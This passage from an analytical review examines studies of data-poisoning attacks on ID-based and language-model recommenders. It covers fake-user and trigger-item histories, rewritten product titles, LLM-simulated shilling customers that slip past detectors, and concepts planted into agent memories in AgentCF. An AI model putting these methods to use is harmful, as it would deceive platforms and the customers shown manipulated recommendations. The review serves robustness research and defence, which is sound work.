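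These tests show that a standard attack can fail for reasons unrelated to text, but they can't replace a control group, because their datasets, targets and budgets may all differ from those in the RecFormer study. In RecFormer's case, one possible reason is the order of items in the fake histories. Heuristic methods such as random and bandwagon choose which items a fake user has rated but don't put them in a meaningful order. RecFormer learns to predict the next item from the ones before it, so the target's position in the fake history may matter a great deal.

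### Fake users that did promote their targets

In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang and colleagues tested random and bandwagon attacks on MoRec and UniSRec. They used another Amazon beauty dataset, with 13,952 users, and chose target items that the recommenders almost never showed. The more fake users they added, the more often the targets reached the top 50. They plotted the results as curves, without a table, and concluded that injection attacks "can greatly increase the visibility of target items".

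In the same paper, they nevertheless describe ID-free recommenders as almost immune to existing attacks. They reach this judgement for fake users because an effective attack needed fake accounts amounting to more than 0.1% of users, which they regard as impractical. On their beauty dataset, however, 0.1% is about 14 accounts, which one person could plausibly create by hand. On their largest dataset, of office products, which has 640,066 users, it is about 640 accounts.

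*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which tests attacks on conventional recommenders, allows attackers a larger share of fake users, 1% by default. It also averages its results over ten runs with different targets and starting points, to reduce the kind of noise that makes the RecFormer results hard to interpret. *IndirectAD* reports gains in exposure with fake profiles at only 0.05%, which would be seven accounts on the beauty dataset.

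An attack's size as a percentage of users is a poor guide to its strength. In the linear model, fourteen fake customers would have the same effect on an ID-based item with two real buyers whether the platform had 14,000 users or 14 million. Platform size does matter for a text-based item, because a larger platform has more data on similar items.

The beauty dataset offers little protection of this kind. It has 20,663 interactions for 9,247 items, about two per item. For a text encoding of 300 numbers, the average leverage could be as high as 300/20,663, or about 0.015. At that leverage, fourteen fakes would move a prediction by about 17%, compared with 82% for an ID-based item with two genuine interactions. The success of fake users in this pilot experiment is still compatible with the argument that text weakens such attacks, because they may have succeeded only because the text-based model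 had too few genuine interactions to learn from.

Wang and colleagues also combined fake users with rewritten item text on four ID-free models and two datasets. In all 16 combinations, the targets appeared in more lists than with rewritten text alone. On the beauty data, adding random profiles raised the hit ratio at 50 from 2.8% to 3.4% on MoRec, from 5.1% to 7.9% on UniSRec and from 7.4% to 9.9% on RecFormer. The RecFormer increase is notable because fake users had achieved so little on that model in the earlier study.

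The two RecFormer results are still compatible. Rewritten text had already brought these targets closer to the top 50, where a small boost can put an item in many more lists. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of fake users in the combined attack or a result for fake users alone. ZESRec's hit ratio also rose, from 3.2% to 4.4%, so in this experiment it presumably trained on the attacked data rather than another platform's.

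### The missing control

Neither study attacked an ID-based recommender with the same targets and fake users, so neither shows whether text makes a recommender more robust. The attack on RecFormer had little effect, but the same 100 accounts might have achieved equally little against SASRec. SASRec's curve might also have risen faster than the curves for MoRec and UniSRec. The two studies can't serve as controls for each other either, because Zhang and colleagues spread their fakes over a random tenth of a catalogue in which every item had at least five interactions, while Wang and colleagues promoted obscure items in much sparser data.

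No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment with that control added. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* tested fake users on TALLRec again in 2025, but those users interacted with items whose titles contained a trigger. The attack succeeded in most cases when the trigger was present. This shows that the model had learned the trigger, but it does not show that ordinary fake users can promote an ordinary item. TALLRec was also trained on only 16 examples, one of which was the poison.

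*AlignPoison*, by a different group, contains the closest later test of ordinary fake users. Zhang and colleagues made random histories 1% of the training data and looked at users who had just interacted with a chosen popular item. The share of these users with the target in their top ten rose by 0.1 percentage points on industrial products, 1.3 on short videos and not at all on office products. This agrees with the weak results on RecFormer. But better-placed fakes worked well on the same model, so the failure of random ones is not evidence that it resists fake interactions in general.

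## Studies that attack both kinds of model under the same conditions

To find out whether text protects a recommender, researchers have to poison an ID-based model and a text-based model in the same way and compare the damage. Such comparisons on older rating systems and on graph models provide part of the evidence missing from the fake-user experiments on MoRec, UniSRec and RecFormer.

### What a fair comparison needs

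A study should train the language-model recommender and the ID-based one on the same records, with the same fake profiles and target items. Ideally, the two models differ only in how they represent items. Yuan and colleagues built such pairs of models but did not poison their training data.

The models' accuracy before the attack matters too, because a system that shows everyone the same 50 items regardless of the data is immune to fake users but useless. *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability* compares three models on Amazon electronics data: NeuMF and SVD, which learn from interactions, and a model that uses TF-IDF, a weighted count of the words in a text. NeuMF was accurate but susceptible to poisoning. The TF-IDF model predicted poorly even without an attack, so a platform would gain little by switching to it, however well it withstood fake users.

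The same target item can also have different exposure in each model before the attack, because text-based recommenders tend to show obscure items more often. If an attack adds one percentage point to the item's exposure in both models, exposure rises 101-fold where it started at 0.01% but only threefold where it started at 0.5%.

The hardest condition to meet is giving the attacker the same freedom to adapt to each model. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey describes an attacker who tunes the fake data against the victim model or against a surrogate, a stand-in trained without access to the real system. Fake profiles tuned against one model may fail on another simply because they don't suit it. A thorough study would therefore run two tests. The first would give both models the same fake profiles, to isolate the effect of the item representation. The second would let the attacker design the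 best fakes for each model with equal resources, to show how much protection remains when the attacker adapts.

The attacker's goal must also be the same for both kinds of model. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a whole system, often by a rival platform, from attacks that promote or demote particular items. A model can keep its overall accuracy and still recommend one fraudulent product to thousands of people.

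Few of these choices are standard. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues call the evaluation protocols for trustworthy language-model recommenders "highly fragmented".

### An early comparison with item content

The idea that content might protect a recommender is older than language models. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007) simulated attacks on several kinds of collaborative filtering, including a hybrid that used item content. They used a public MovieLens dataset in which 943 people rated 1,682 films from one to five stars, so an attack size of 1% meant about ten fake profiles.

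A user-based algorithm predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar people, so an attacker can change the prediction by adding fake profiles that resemble that person. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a reader called Alice. The genuine user most similar to her gave a certain book two stars, so the system predicts that she will dislike it. An attacker then adds three profiles that give the book five stars. One of them matches Alice's other ratings perfectly, so it replaces the genuine user as the closest match and changes the prediction to five.

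On the film data, the strongest standard attack on the user-based algorithm gave each filler film its average rating, so that the fake profiles resembled many real ones. With enough profiles, it could lift a film from the overall mean of 3.6 stars to almost five. A bandwagon attack was nearly as effective, and a random attack was less effective.

An item-based algorithm compares films by the pattern of ratings they receive, then recommends films similar to those a person liked. It withstood the average-rating attack much better, and earlier research had suggested that it might be significantly more robust in general. The group then designed the segment attack to target it. This attack gives top ratings to the target film and a few well-known films of the same type, such as *Psycho* and *The Shining* for a horror film, and the lowest rating to the filler films. The algorithm then treats the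 target as similar to the horror classics. With 1% fake profiles, the segment attack reached a hit ratio of about 30% in top-ten lists, presumably among the horror fans it was aimed at. The average-rating attack had needed 10% fake profiles to reach the same ratio across all users.

Mobasher and colleagues concluded that user-based and item-based algorithms are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, but that the item-based algorithm is "far more robust overall" (quoted in Greg Linden's 2007 review, *Attacking recommender systems*).

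The hybrid extended the item-based algorithm by combining similarity in ratings with similarity in content. A simple way to combine the two is a weighted average:

combined similarity = (1 − a) × rating similarity + a × content similarity

Fake profiles can change only the first term. To illustrate when this helps, suppose a = 0.5 and fake ratings raise the target's rating similarity to a horror classic from 0.1 to 0.9. A genuine competitor has a rating similarity of 0.6 and a content similarity of 0.7.

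| Film | Content similarity | Combined similarity before | Combined similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is a comedy | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Target is a horror film | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Genuine competitor | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With ratings alone, either target would rank above the competitor. Adding content data keeps the comedy below the competitor, but the horror film still ranks above it. A hybrid of this type protects customers mainly from items that don't belong in their recommendations, but the segment attack is designed to promote items that seem to belong.

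Mobasher and colleagues wrote that hybrids "may provide a higher degree of robustness". Williams, a co-author, claimed more strongly in his 2006 thesis that hybrid and model-based methods reduce attacks from serious blows to "mere annoyances for the most part". He added that no collaborative system could be entirely unaffected as long as it accepts new profiles and lets them influence its output.

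The study supports the first half of the argument about text, that content can dilute fake interactions. It could not test the second half because it defined attacks as fake profiles, which left the content unchanged. A commenter on Linden's post argued that systems based on similarity in the data itself are safe because users generally can't change that data. This is plausible for a film's genre or cast, but false on a marketplace where sellers write the product descriptions.

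### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A second group of experiments measures how well recommenders handle bad data that no attacker planted. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues treat robustness to this noise as separate from robustness to attacks. The noise comes from accidental clicks, clickbait, and people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top of a list. Researchers can simulate it by adding random interactions to the training data.

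A model that tolerates random noise may still be easy to attack, because the noise is spread over the whole catalogue. The Amazon sports data that Ding and colleagues used have about 16 interactions per item, so random noise amounting to 10% of the data would add 1.6 interactions to the average item. In the ridge model with λ = 1, this moves an average ID-based item's prediction about 9% of the way to the false value. Other items' predictions move too, so few items change rank. An attacker who controls accounts equal to 1% of the dataset's users can direct about 356 fake interactions at a single item. That is just over 1% of the number added by the random noise, but it moves the item's prediction 95% of the way to the false value.

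Language models do offer ways to reduce noise. Some methods that Wang and colleagues describe train the recommender to maximise the mutual information between what it learns from interactions and a language model's encoding of the text. This favours patterns that appear in both, so patterns that appear only in noisy interactions lose influence. Other methods use a language model to identify suspicious interactions, then remove them, replace them or give them less weight.

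Alignment of this kind should also weaken crude attacks. A fake customer who buys the target along with random fillers creates links between items whose texts have little in common. A segment attack links the target to items of the same type, so its links fit the text and may not be weakened. A test with random noise would not reveal this difference.

A platform can also keep its ID-based recommender and use a language model to defend it. LoRec, another system in the survey, prompts a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. The recommender itself does not need to read item text, because LoRec changes only these weights. Comparing an undefended ID-based model with a text-based model that has such a defense would therefore wrongly attribute the defense's effect to the text representation.

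### A large comparison on graphs

The most extensive matched comparison comes from a neighbouring field. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) studied networks of papers or products in which each node has a text. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from its own features and those of the nodes it links to. The task was to assign every node to a category, such as a paper's research area.

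Ma and colleagues used eight ways to turn text into features. Three take vectors directly from large language models, and three use smaller language models. In the other two, TAPE and KEA, GPT-3.5 first writes explanations or extracts key phrases, which smaller models then encode. They fed each set of features into three kinds of graph network (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), for 24 models in total. For the baseline, they fed shallow text features, mostly weighted or unweighted word counts, into the same three networks.

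There were four datasets:

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (scientific papers) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 |
| Pubmed (papers on diabetes) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 |
| Ogbn-products (Amazon products bought together, a sample) | 12,011 | 21,987 | 47 |
| Tape-arxiv23 (computer science papers from 2023 on, a sample) | 13,167 | 23,735 | 40 |

Six attacks added or removed links. Three of them tried to get particular well-connected nodes misclassified and changed one to five links for each node. The other three tried to lower overall accuracy. Two of these changed 5% or 20% of all links, and the third, a simpler method, changed 10% or 40%. Three more attacks altered the texts of the training nodes, one by adding typing errors, one by substituting words, and one, called MAYA, by paraphrasing whole passages. The attacker knew the links, the texts and some of the category labels,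 but not the victim model. All models therefore trained on the same poisoned links. This meets the first test of a fair comparison but does not cover attackers who adapt to each model. Ma and colleagues ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

They reported accuracy after the attack and the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on clean data. The table gives the relative drop in per cent under the heavier versions of Nettack (a targeted link attack) and Mettack (a general link attack), and under the paraphrasing attack. It shows the values for the GCN models and the lowest and highest values for the eight language-model versions.

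| Dataset | Nettack: baseline | Nettack: language models | Mettack: baseline | Mettack: language models | MAYA: baseline | MAYA: language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.0 | 20.6 to 31.9 | 7.9 | 4.5 to 8.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 to 1.2 |
| Pubmed | 20.7 | 6.2 to 12.8 | 14.0 | 7.5 to 16.9 | 0.8 | −2.0 to 4.7 |
| Ogbn-products | 11.3 | 3.3 to 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 to 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 17.7 | 9.9 to 18.3 | 11.6 | 4.2 to 9.8 | 7.9 | 0.2 to 6.2 |

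Language-model features helped against false links. Across all three networks, the language-model versions had a smaller relative drop than the baseline in 87 of 96 comparisons under Nettack and in 81 of 96 under Mettack. TAPE and E5-Large, one of the smaller language models, had a smaller drop in every comparison. The advantage over the baseline tended to grow as the attacker changed more links.

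The accuracy figures make the benefit look larger than it is, because the language-model versions were already more accurate before any attack. The next table shows the percentage by which the best language-model GCN's accuracy exceeded the baseline's.

| Dataset | Lead on clean data | Lead after Mettack |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Pubmed | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Ogbn-products | 30.2% | 32.1% |
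| Tape-arxiv23 | 29.0% | 39.8% |

On the product data, nearly all of the 32% lead existed without an attack. Only the amount the lead grew under attack is evidence of robustness, though a platform that wants accurate categories may care only about the total lead.

### When the attacker changes the text

Ma and colleagues conclude that the language-model versions are also more robust to altered text. With altered text, these versions were more accurate than the baseline in nearly every case and lost a smaller share of their accuracy on most of the data. Under the paraphrasing attack, they lost a smaller share in 64 of 72 comparisons on Cora, the products and the newer papers. On Pubmed, however, 20 of the 24 language-model versions lost a larger share than the baseline. The GCN with E5-Large features, for example, lost 4.7%, against 0.8% for the baseline.

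These losses are small, and Pubmed's baseline had little to lose. But the problem grew when Ma and colleagues combined paraphrased text with false links, an attack they reported for the GCN with three sets of features. On Pubmed, adding the paraphrases to Mettack's false links lowered accuracy by another 0.7 percentage points for the baseline, 3.7 for the TAPE version and 7.6 for the E5-Large version. The total relative drop from clean data was about 15% for the baseline, 13% for TAPE and 17% for E5-Large. The E5-Large version had been much more robust than the baseline when the attacker could change only links, but it became slightly less robust when the attacker could also change text. It still classified more papers correctly than the baseline, 77.1% against 73.4%.

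On the product data, the paraphrases did little extra damage to any version. Whether text is a serious weakness therefore depends on the data, even with the same encoder and attack. Fine-tuning on altered texts may damage the encoder itself, which could explain E5-Large's losses, but TAPE also fine-tunes an encoder and lost less.

### Why the features helped

Ma and colleagues credit the quality of the features for the robustness to false links. For each paper in Pubmed, they measured what share of the papers with the most similar vectors belonged to the same category. The share was 76% for the shallow features, 92% for TAPE and 93% for E5-Large. If a paper's text already gives it a vector similar to those of other papers in its category, a few misleading links are less likely to get it misclassified. The vectors of linked papers also stayed more alike under attack.

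This fits the results for the two best encoders, but it can't be the whole explanation. ModernBert, another of the smaller language models, also scored 93% on that measure, yet its GAT version lost 16.0% of its accuracy on Pubmed under Mettack, slightly more than the baseline's 15.5%.

The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of features. On Pubmed, Mettack reduced the accuracy of a GCN with shallow features (word counts) by 14.0%. The best language-model features cut that loss to 7.5%, while switching to GraphSAGE and keeping the word counts cut it to 6.1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE is less sensitive because it keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours', so false neighbours can't overwrite them.

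Ma and colleagues also considered whether the language models had seen the answers in training, since Cora, Pubmed and the product data are older than many of the models. The baseline did compare better on Tape-arxiv23, whose papers are too recent for several of the models to have seen. To test for leakage, the researchers fine-tuned E5-Large with different shares of the test data mixed into its training data. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but left the relative drop largely unchanged, and the advantage over the baseline remained with no overlap. They concluded that leaked answers do not explain most of the robustness.

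### From classifying products to ranking them

Ma and colleagues argue that their results "naturally generalize" to other graph tasks, because all of these combine features along links. This is somewhat plausible for graph-based recommenders such as LightGCN, which pass information between users and the items they have interacted with, so informative item features could outweigh false links there too. It is less plausible for sequence models such as SASRec and MoRec.

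The larger difficulty is that text is more informative in classification than in recommendation. A paper's abstract usually reveals its research area, and a title is normally enough to tell a camera from a book, so good text features can replace the information that an attacker destroys in the links. A title is less useful for predicting which of two similar cameras a customer will buy. On MIND, as described earlier, a frozen encoding of the headline was less accurate than plain IDs. A recommender therefore has to keep relying on interactions, including fake ones, where a classifier could fall back on text.

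The baseline also differs from an ID-based recommender because it uses shallow text features, so products with similar descriptions resemble each other there too. In terms of the leverage argument, both models in the comparison already share evidence between similar items. The study therefore measures the effect of reading the text better, whereas a comparison with an ID-based recommender would measure the effect of reading text at all. That effect could be larger, or it could be smaller if fine-tuning lets the model treat each title almost as an ID.

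The attackers differ too. Mettack could add or delete links anywhere in the network, up to 20% of the total, or about 4,400 changes on the product data. Someone who registers fake accounts can add interactions but can't delete a real customer's purchases. If fake accounts make up 1% of users and are as active as average customers, they add only about 1% to the data. They also concentrate on promoting one item, which a relative drop in overall accuracy would hardly reflect.

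The text results are weak evidence about sellers who rewrite their own listings. The paraphrasing attack altered training texts to cause errors without changing what the texts meant, and Ma and colleagues measured accuracy over the whole test set. A seller instead edits the listing about to be ranked, wants to raise that one item's score, and can change what the text claims.

Ma and colleagues propose a defence that deletes every link between nodes whose language-model vectors are too dissimilar. On Pubmed, this raised the TAPE version's accuracy under Mettack from 84.9% to 94.2%, higher than the 93.1% it reached on the original clean data. Papers mostly cite others on related subjects, so the deleted links were largely harmful or uninformative. In recommendation, however, customers routinely buy items whose descriptions have nothing in common. A recommender that discarded those purchases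 would lose part of the collaborative signal, and it would still keep an attacker's fake links if the attacker had chosen similar items.

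## Fake interactions designed for language-model recommenders

Random and bandwagon attacks date from when recommenders learned only from ratings. If these attacks do little against a language model, an attacker will design fake users that work better against it. Resistance to the standard attacks therefore matters little unless it also holds against adapted ones, and in one generative recommender it did not.

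### A popular item before the target

*AlignPoison* (Zhang et al., October 2026) attacked a generative recommender that identifies each item by a three-part semantic ID. The recommender uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, to generate the next item's ID from the IDs in a user's history. The attackers could see the catalogue, request recommendations for any history, and add fake histories amounting to 0.5% or 1% of the training data. They could not change item text, prompts or IDs.

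The researchers chose targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and paired each with a trigger, one of the 20 most popular items. In the simplest version of the attack, a fake history consists of random items, then the trigger, then the target. The table shows how much the target's top-ten hit rate rose, in percentage points, among test histories that end with the trigger.

| Dataset | Random items, no trigger (1%) | Random items, then trigger (0.5%) | Random items, then trigger (1%) | Selected items, then trigger (0.5%) | Selected items, then trigger (1%) |
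|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.1 | 19.9 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.0 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

One test history from the industrial data contained cutting oil, an angle gauge and the trigger item, a digital caliper. The target, a metal clamp, was missing from the top 50 recommendations before the attack and ranked first after it. The codes of the caliper and the clamp have no part in common, so shared content can't have helped the model link them.

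Results probably vary a good deal between training runs. On the videos, doubling the number of fakes slightly lowered the effect of the simple attack, and on office products it cut the effect of a version with popular filler items from 11.5 points to 5.0. Many of the industrial results are also multiples of 1/75, so that test set may contain only about 75 histories. Noise can't explain the gap between 0.1 and 43.3 points, but differences of a few points between methods mean little.

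### Why a conditional link needs few fakes

Fake data have more influence in a narrow situation because genuine data about it are scarcer. For example, in MicroLens, each trigger appears about 300 to 500 times among the 37,842 interactions in the training data. If the 1% budget refers to interactions, the attacker adds about 380 histories, or 19 per target if there are 20 pairs.

If the model simply counted which items come next, a trigger with 400 genuine successors would have 419 after the attack, and the target would make up 4.5% of them. Few genuine items are likely to match that share, because the other successors are spread over a large catalogue. But the same 19 fakes account for only 0.05% of all steps in the data, and the attacker would need about 1,800 fakes per target to reach 4.5%. Random histories help the attacker even less, because they place the target after 19 different items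 and hardly ever repeat a link.

A conditional link has the drawback of reaching fewer users. Zhang and colleagues measure its effect only on histories that end with the trigger, whereas exposure is measured across all users. A trigger that appears 400 times makes up about 1% of the interactions. If it is also the latest item for about 1% of users, a rise of 23 points among them adds only 0.24 points to overall exposure. Comparing the 23 points directly with another study's exposure figure would exaggerate the attack's reach almost a hundredfold.

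The measure may also understate the effect of random histories, because it leaves out any rise in target exposure among users without the trigger. The appendix to *AlignPoison* describes a set of test histories without the trigger, but the tables give no target exposure for that set.

### Choosing the items before the trigger

The full AlignPoison method replaces the random items at the start of each fake history with one or two items that the attacker finds by querying the recommender. The attacker chooses items that the recommender often recommends and after which it already ranks the trigger highly. Real users are more likely to reach the trigger through these items, so the fake histories resemble the situations in which the attacker wants the target to appear.

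This mainly reduces the number of fake accounts an attack needs. With a budget of 0.5%, it raised the effect from 19.9 to 36.7 points on industrial products and roughly doubled it on the videos. With a budget of 1%, it made almost no difference on office products. The method also worked on the videos with Llama-3.2-1B instead of Qwen, with an effect of 18.7 points.

A platform would have had trouble noticing the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried FAP, a detector that treats accounts as more suspicious if they are connected to known suspects. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, hardly better than picking accounts at random. Ordinary accuracy was not a clear warning sign either. With 1% fake users, the share of histories without the trigger for which the correct next item made the top ten went from 8% to 9% on industrial products, from 13%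 to 12% on office products and from 6% to 5% on videos.

### The missing ID-based control

These results don't show that a generative recommender is easier to poison than an ID-based one, because Zhang and colleagues did not attack an ID-based recommender. They compared their attack with other attacks on the same generative model. According to the appendix, the clean model in each comparison receives the same test histories but has no fakes in its training data.

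SASRec might be just as vulnerable. The counting argument relies only on steps from one item to the next, and SASRec learns these from IDs. On some of Ding and colleagues' datasets, SASRec reproduced these steps better than the generative recommender TIGER. *IndirectAD* also used a trigger item successfully against an ID-based model.

Zhang and colleagues say the weakness depends on decoding, the process by which the model writes out a code part by part. But on industrial products with a 1% budget, random items followed by the trigger achieved 43.3 of the 52.4 points without using any information about decoding. The obvious test of their explanation would be an ID-based control.

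The experiment also provides little evidence about recommenders that read titles. Qwen's input contains only codes, made of symbols that are very unlikely to have appeared in its pretraining data. Text matters only because it determines which products share parts of a code. In theory, this sharing should limit how much a few fake histories can teach the model about a single item, but it clearly did not protect these targets.

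### A hidden prompt and a rewritten title

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, attacked a model that reads item titles. They used SPRec with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but trained it only with ordinary fine-tuning and omitted the later rounds of training on its own recommendations. The attacker, who knew neither the model nor the platform's prompt, used 20% of the interactions and a limited number of queries to infer a similar prompt and train a smaller Llama model as a stand-in.

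The attack then rewrote the titles of five of the least popular items and added fake users amounting to 2% of the real ones. For example, it added "Long-Wearing" and the pencil's weight to the title "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray". The platform trained on the new titles, so this was poisoning in the strict sense.

The table converts the hit ratios at 50 into numbers of real users. The last column gives the average exposure of all items in the catalogue.

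| Dataset | Fake users | Before | After | Users reached, before and after | Average item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 805 | 0.032% | 0.093% | 13 and 37 of 40,226 | 0.092% |
| Steam (games) | 598 | 0.084% | 0.164% | 25 and 49 of 29,876 | 0.156% |
| Goodreads (books) | 121 | 0% | 0.066% | 0 and 4 of 6,031 | 1.23% |

The Beauty result can be read as evidence of vulnerability, because exposure nearly tripled even though the attacker could see neither the prompt nor the model. On a platform with 100 million users, the same gain of 0.06 percentage points would reach about 61,000 more people.

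The attack's results can also be read as evidence of resistance to poisoning. The attacker needed about 33 fake accounts, plus a rewritten title, for each additional real user. On Beauty and Steam, the attack raised very unpopular items only to about average exposure, and on Goodreads they stayed far below average. On a platform with 100 million users, a 2% budget would require two million fake accounts.

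An ID-based recommender might have been much easier to poison. In the linear model, if each of the 805 accounts interacted with one of the five targets, an ID-based item with five genuine interactions would move 96% of the way to the attacker's value. But the fake histories may have contained the targets less often than that. Zhao and colleagues include the targets among the candidates for each position, then choose the item that makes the history most like an average real one. This rule doesn't guarantee that a target appears.

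The attack design may therefore have been weak, regardless of how resistant the model is. Each fake history starts with a popular item but does not tie the target closely to it, and in *AlignPoison* that tie accounted for most of the effect. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the Beauty values rise in steps that suggest only about 8 hits before the attack and 23 after it.

### Altered titles with and without fake users

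Zhao and colleagues also tested four general-purpose text attacks, which make small changes such as swapping words, misspelling them or inserting punctuation. They retrained the recommender on the altered titles, first without fake users. The table shows the hit ratio at 50 as a percentage, with the result after adding random fake users in brackets.

| Text attack | Beauty | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
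| None | 0.032 | 0 | 0.084 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 0.016 (0.024) | 0.059 (0.056) | 0.106 (0.116) |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.032 (0.045) | 0.019 (0.038) | 0.127 (0.130) |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 0.024 (0.032) | 0.066 (0.055) | 0.127 (0.147) |
| BertAttack (words that fit the context) | 0.020 (0.024) | 0.038 (0.047) | 0.095 (0.121) |

Altering titles alone did not help the target items on Beauty, but it did on the other two datasets. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation worked as well as the full attack, which combines new titles with fake users. Adding random fake users raised the hit ratio in ten of the twelve cases, usually only slightly.

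This table does not show how much of the full attack's gain came from its own titles and how much from its fake users. Zhao and colleagues also plotted the targets' exposure for different shares of fake users. The targets had some exposure even with no fake users, and it rose on all three datasets as the share grew to 2%.

Wang and colleagues found much larger effects when they combined rewritten text with fake users. Their beauty results appeared earlier. On their Instrument dataset, which has 143,843 users, the hit ratios at 50 were as follows:

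| Model | Rewritten text alone | With random fake users | With bandwagon fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 1.61% | 2.45% | 2.23% |
| ZESRec | 2.83% | 3.33% | 3.21% |
| UniSRec | 5.12% | 6.72% | 6.22% |
| RecFormer | 5.44% | 7.82% | 6.71% |

On RecFormer, the random fake users put the average target into about 3,400 more lists. Across both datasets, fake users increased the hit ratio by 11% to 55% over rewritten text alone. Random fake users did better than bandwagon ones in seven of eight comparisons, so popular filler items gave no advantage here.

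Several differences could explain why these hit ratios are so much higher than those of Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues rewrote product descriptions freely, whereas Zhao's team had to keep each title close to the original. The two teams also attacked different kinds of model, and Wang's beauty catalogue has 9,247 items, compared with 54,542 in Zhao's.

Rewritten text has no effect on a pure ID-based model, so the fair test of a combined attack compares the effect of fake users alone on that model with the effect of fake users plus rewritten text on a text-based one. Neither group ran this test. A text-based model could be more robust than an ID-based one to fake users alone but less robust once the attacker also rewrites text.

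### Fake customers played by a language model

Language models can also simulate the fake customers. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used GPT-4o-mini to invent people who would plausibly want the target item, each with an age, an occupation and interests. These simulated customers also chose, rated and reviewed other products, and their reviews mentioned features those products shared with the target. The method is called AgentSA. An earlier version, Agent4SR, appeared in a preprint by Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*. Both papers contain the same main results, so they count as one experiment.

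The researchers attacked four recommenders, none of which is a language-model recommender. Two learn only from ratings, and two combine IDs with the text of customer reviews. The researchers picked ten targets at random from each dataset and added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones (172 for books, 135 for automotive products and 44 for pet supplies). The table shows how often a target then reached the top ten and how often an average item would appear there.

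| Recommender | Books | Automotive | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (ratings only) | 18.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| NeuNMF (ratings only) | 5.5% | 2.3% | 18.9% |
| Dual-tower, reviews and IDs joined early | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Dual-tower, reviews and IDs joined late | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Average item | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

AgentSA did better than every rule-based attack in ten of the twelve combinations, sometimes narrowly. The difference between recommenders was larger, with the same attack achieving far less against the two that use reviews. On automotive products, the target items in those two recommenders ended with about the exposure that randomly chosen items would be expected to get without any attack. The targets' predicted ratings also moved less in these models.

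Text protecting an item from fake ratings would explain this, but the models also differ in structure, so the protection may have come from how the dual-tower models combine and train their inputs. Gu and colleagues also do not report the targets' hit ratios before the attack.

The attackers could also influence the recommender through reviews. On books, replacing the agents' reviews with random vectors that resembled real ones cut the hit ratio of the early-joining model from 1.1% to 0.7%. Anyone with an account can submit text to a platform that learns from customer reviews, so an attacker doesn't need to control the product listing.

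The researchers tested two detectors, including FAP, and both were worse at identifying these simulated customers than at identifying rule-based fakes. The detectors used ratings but not review text, so a platform that checks both might do better. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues also report that the recommender tended to show the target to the least active fifth of customers more often than to customers overall. They suggest that it has too little data on these customers to model their tastes well.

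### Recommenders made of interacting agents

Some experimental recommenders use language models to simulate their users and items. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies one called AgentCF. Each user and item has an agent, which is a language model with a memory written in plain English. A user agent compares two items and revises its notes on the user's taste, and the item agents then revise their own descriptions. An interaction can therefore change an item's text, so the usual distinction between fake-user attacks and text attacks doesn't hold here.

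The experiments used 100 users and between 50 and 200 films. By default, the attackers controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents. In one attack, they planted unusual concepts, such as an obscure theatrical genre, and another language model checked how many honest agents had stored them in memory. With 100 films, the concepts reached about 32% of the honest user agents and 63% of the honest item agents. They reached more of the honest item agents when the same users shared fewer films, with 77% affected at 50 films and 48% at 200.

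A defence that detects and isolates suspicious agents cut the share of affected user agents from 32% to 6%, but the share of affected item agents only from 63% to 47%. Concepts planted in item descriptions spread to users and then to other items, while those planted in user memories reached items but rarely spread to other users. Small changes in wording spread much less than new concepts because the agents corrected the wording when they summarised their memories.

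These percentages are not comparable with hit ratios, because Hu and colleagues measured what the agents remembered, not whether a film rose in anyone's list. Their attackers could also replace the instructions given to the agents they controlled, which is far more power than a person gains by registering fake accounts, and a quarter of all agents is a very large share to control. Systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate, probably because those models more often corrected false content when they updated their memories. Switching to another language model can therefore change such a recommender's robustness, even if the interaction data stay the same.

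## Experiments that change item titles and descriptions

Rewriting an item's text has no effect on a purely ID-based recommender, but the size of its effect on text-based ones varies between studies. In one study of RecFormer, changing a few words of a title multiplied an item's exposure, while in another the same word-swapping method barely worked.

### A few words, chosen with the model's help

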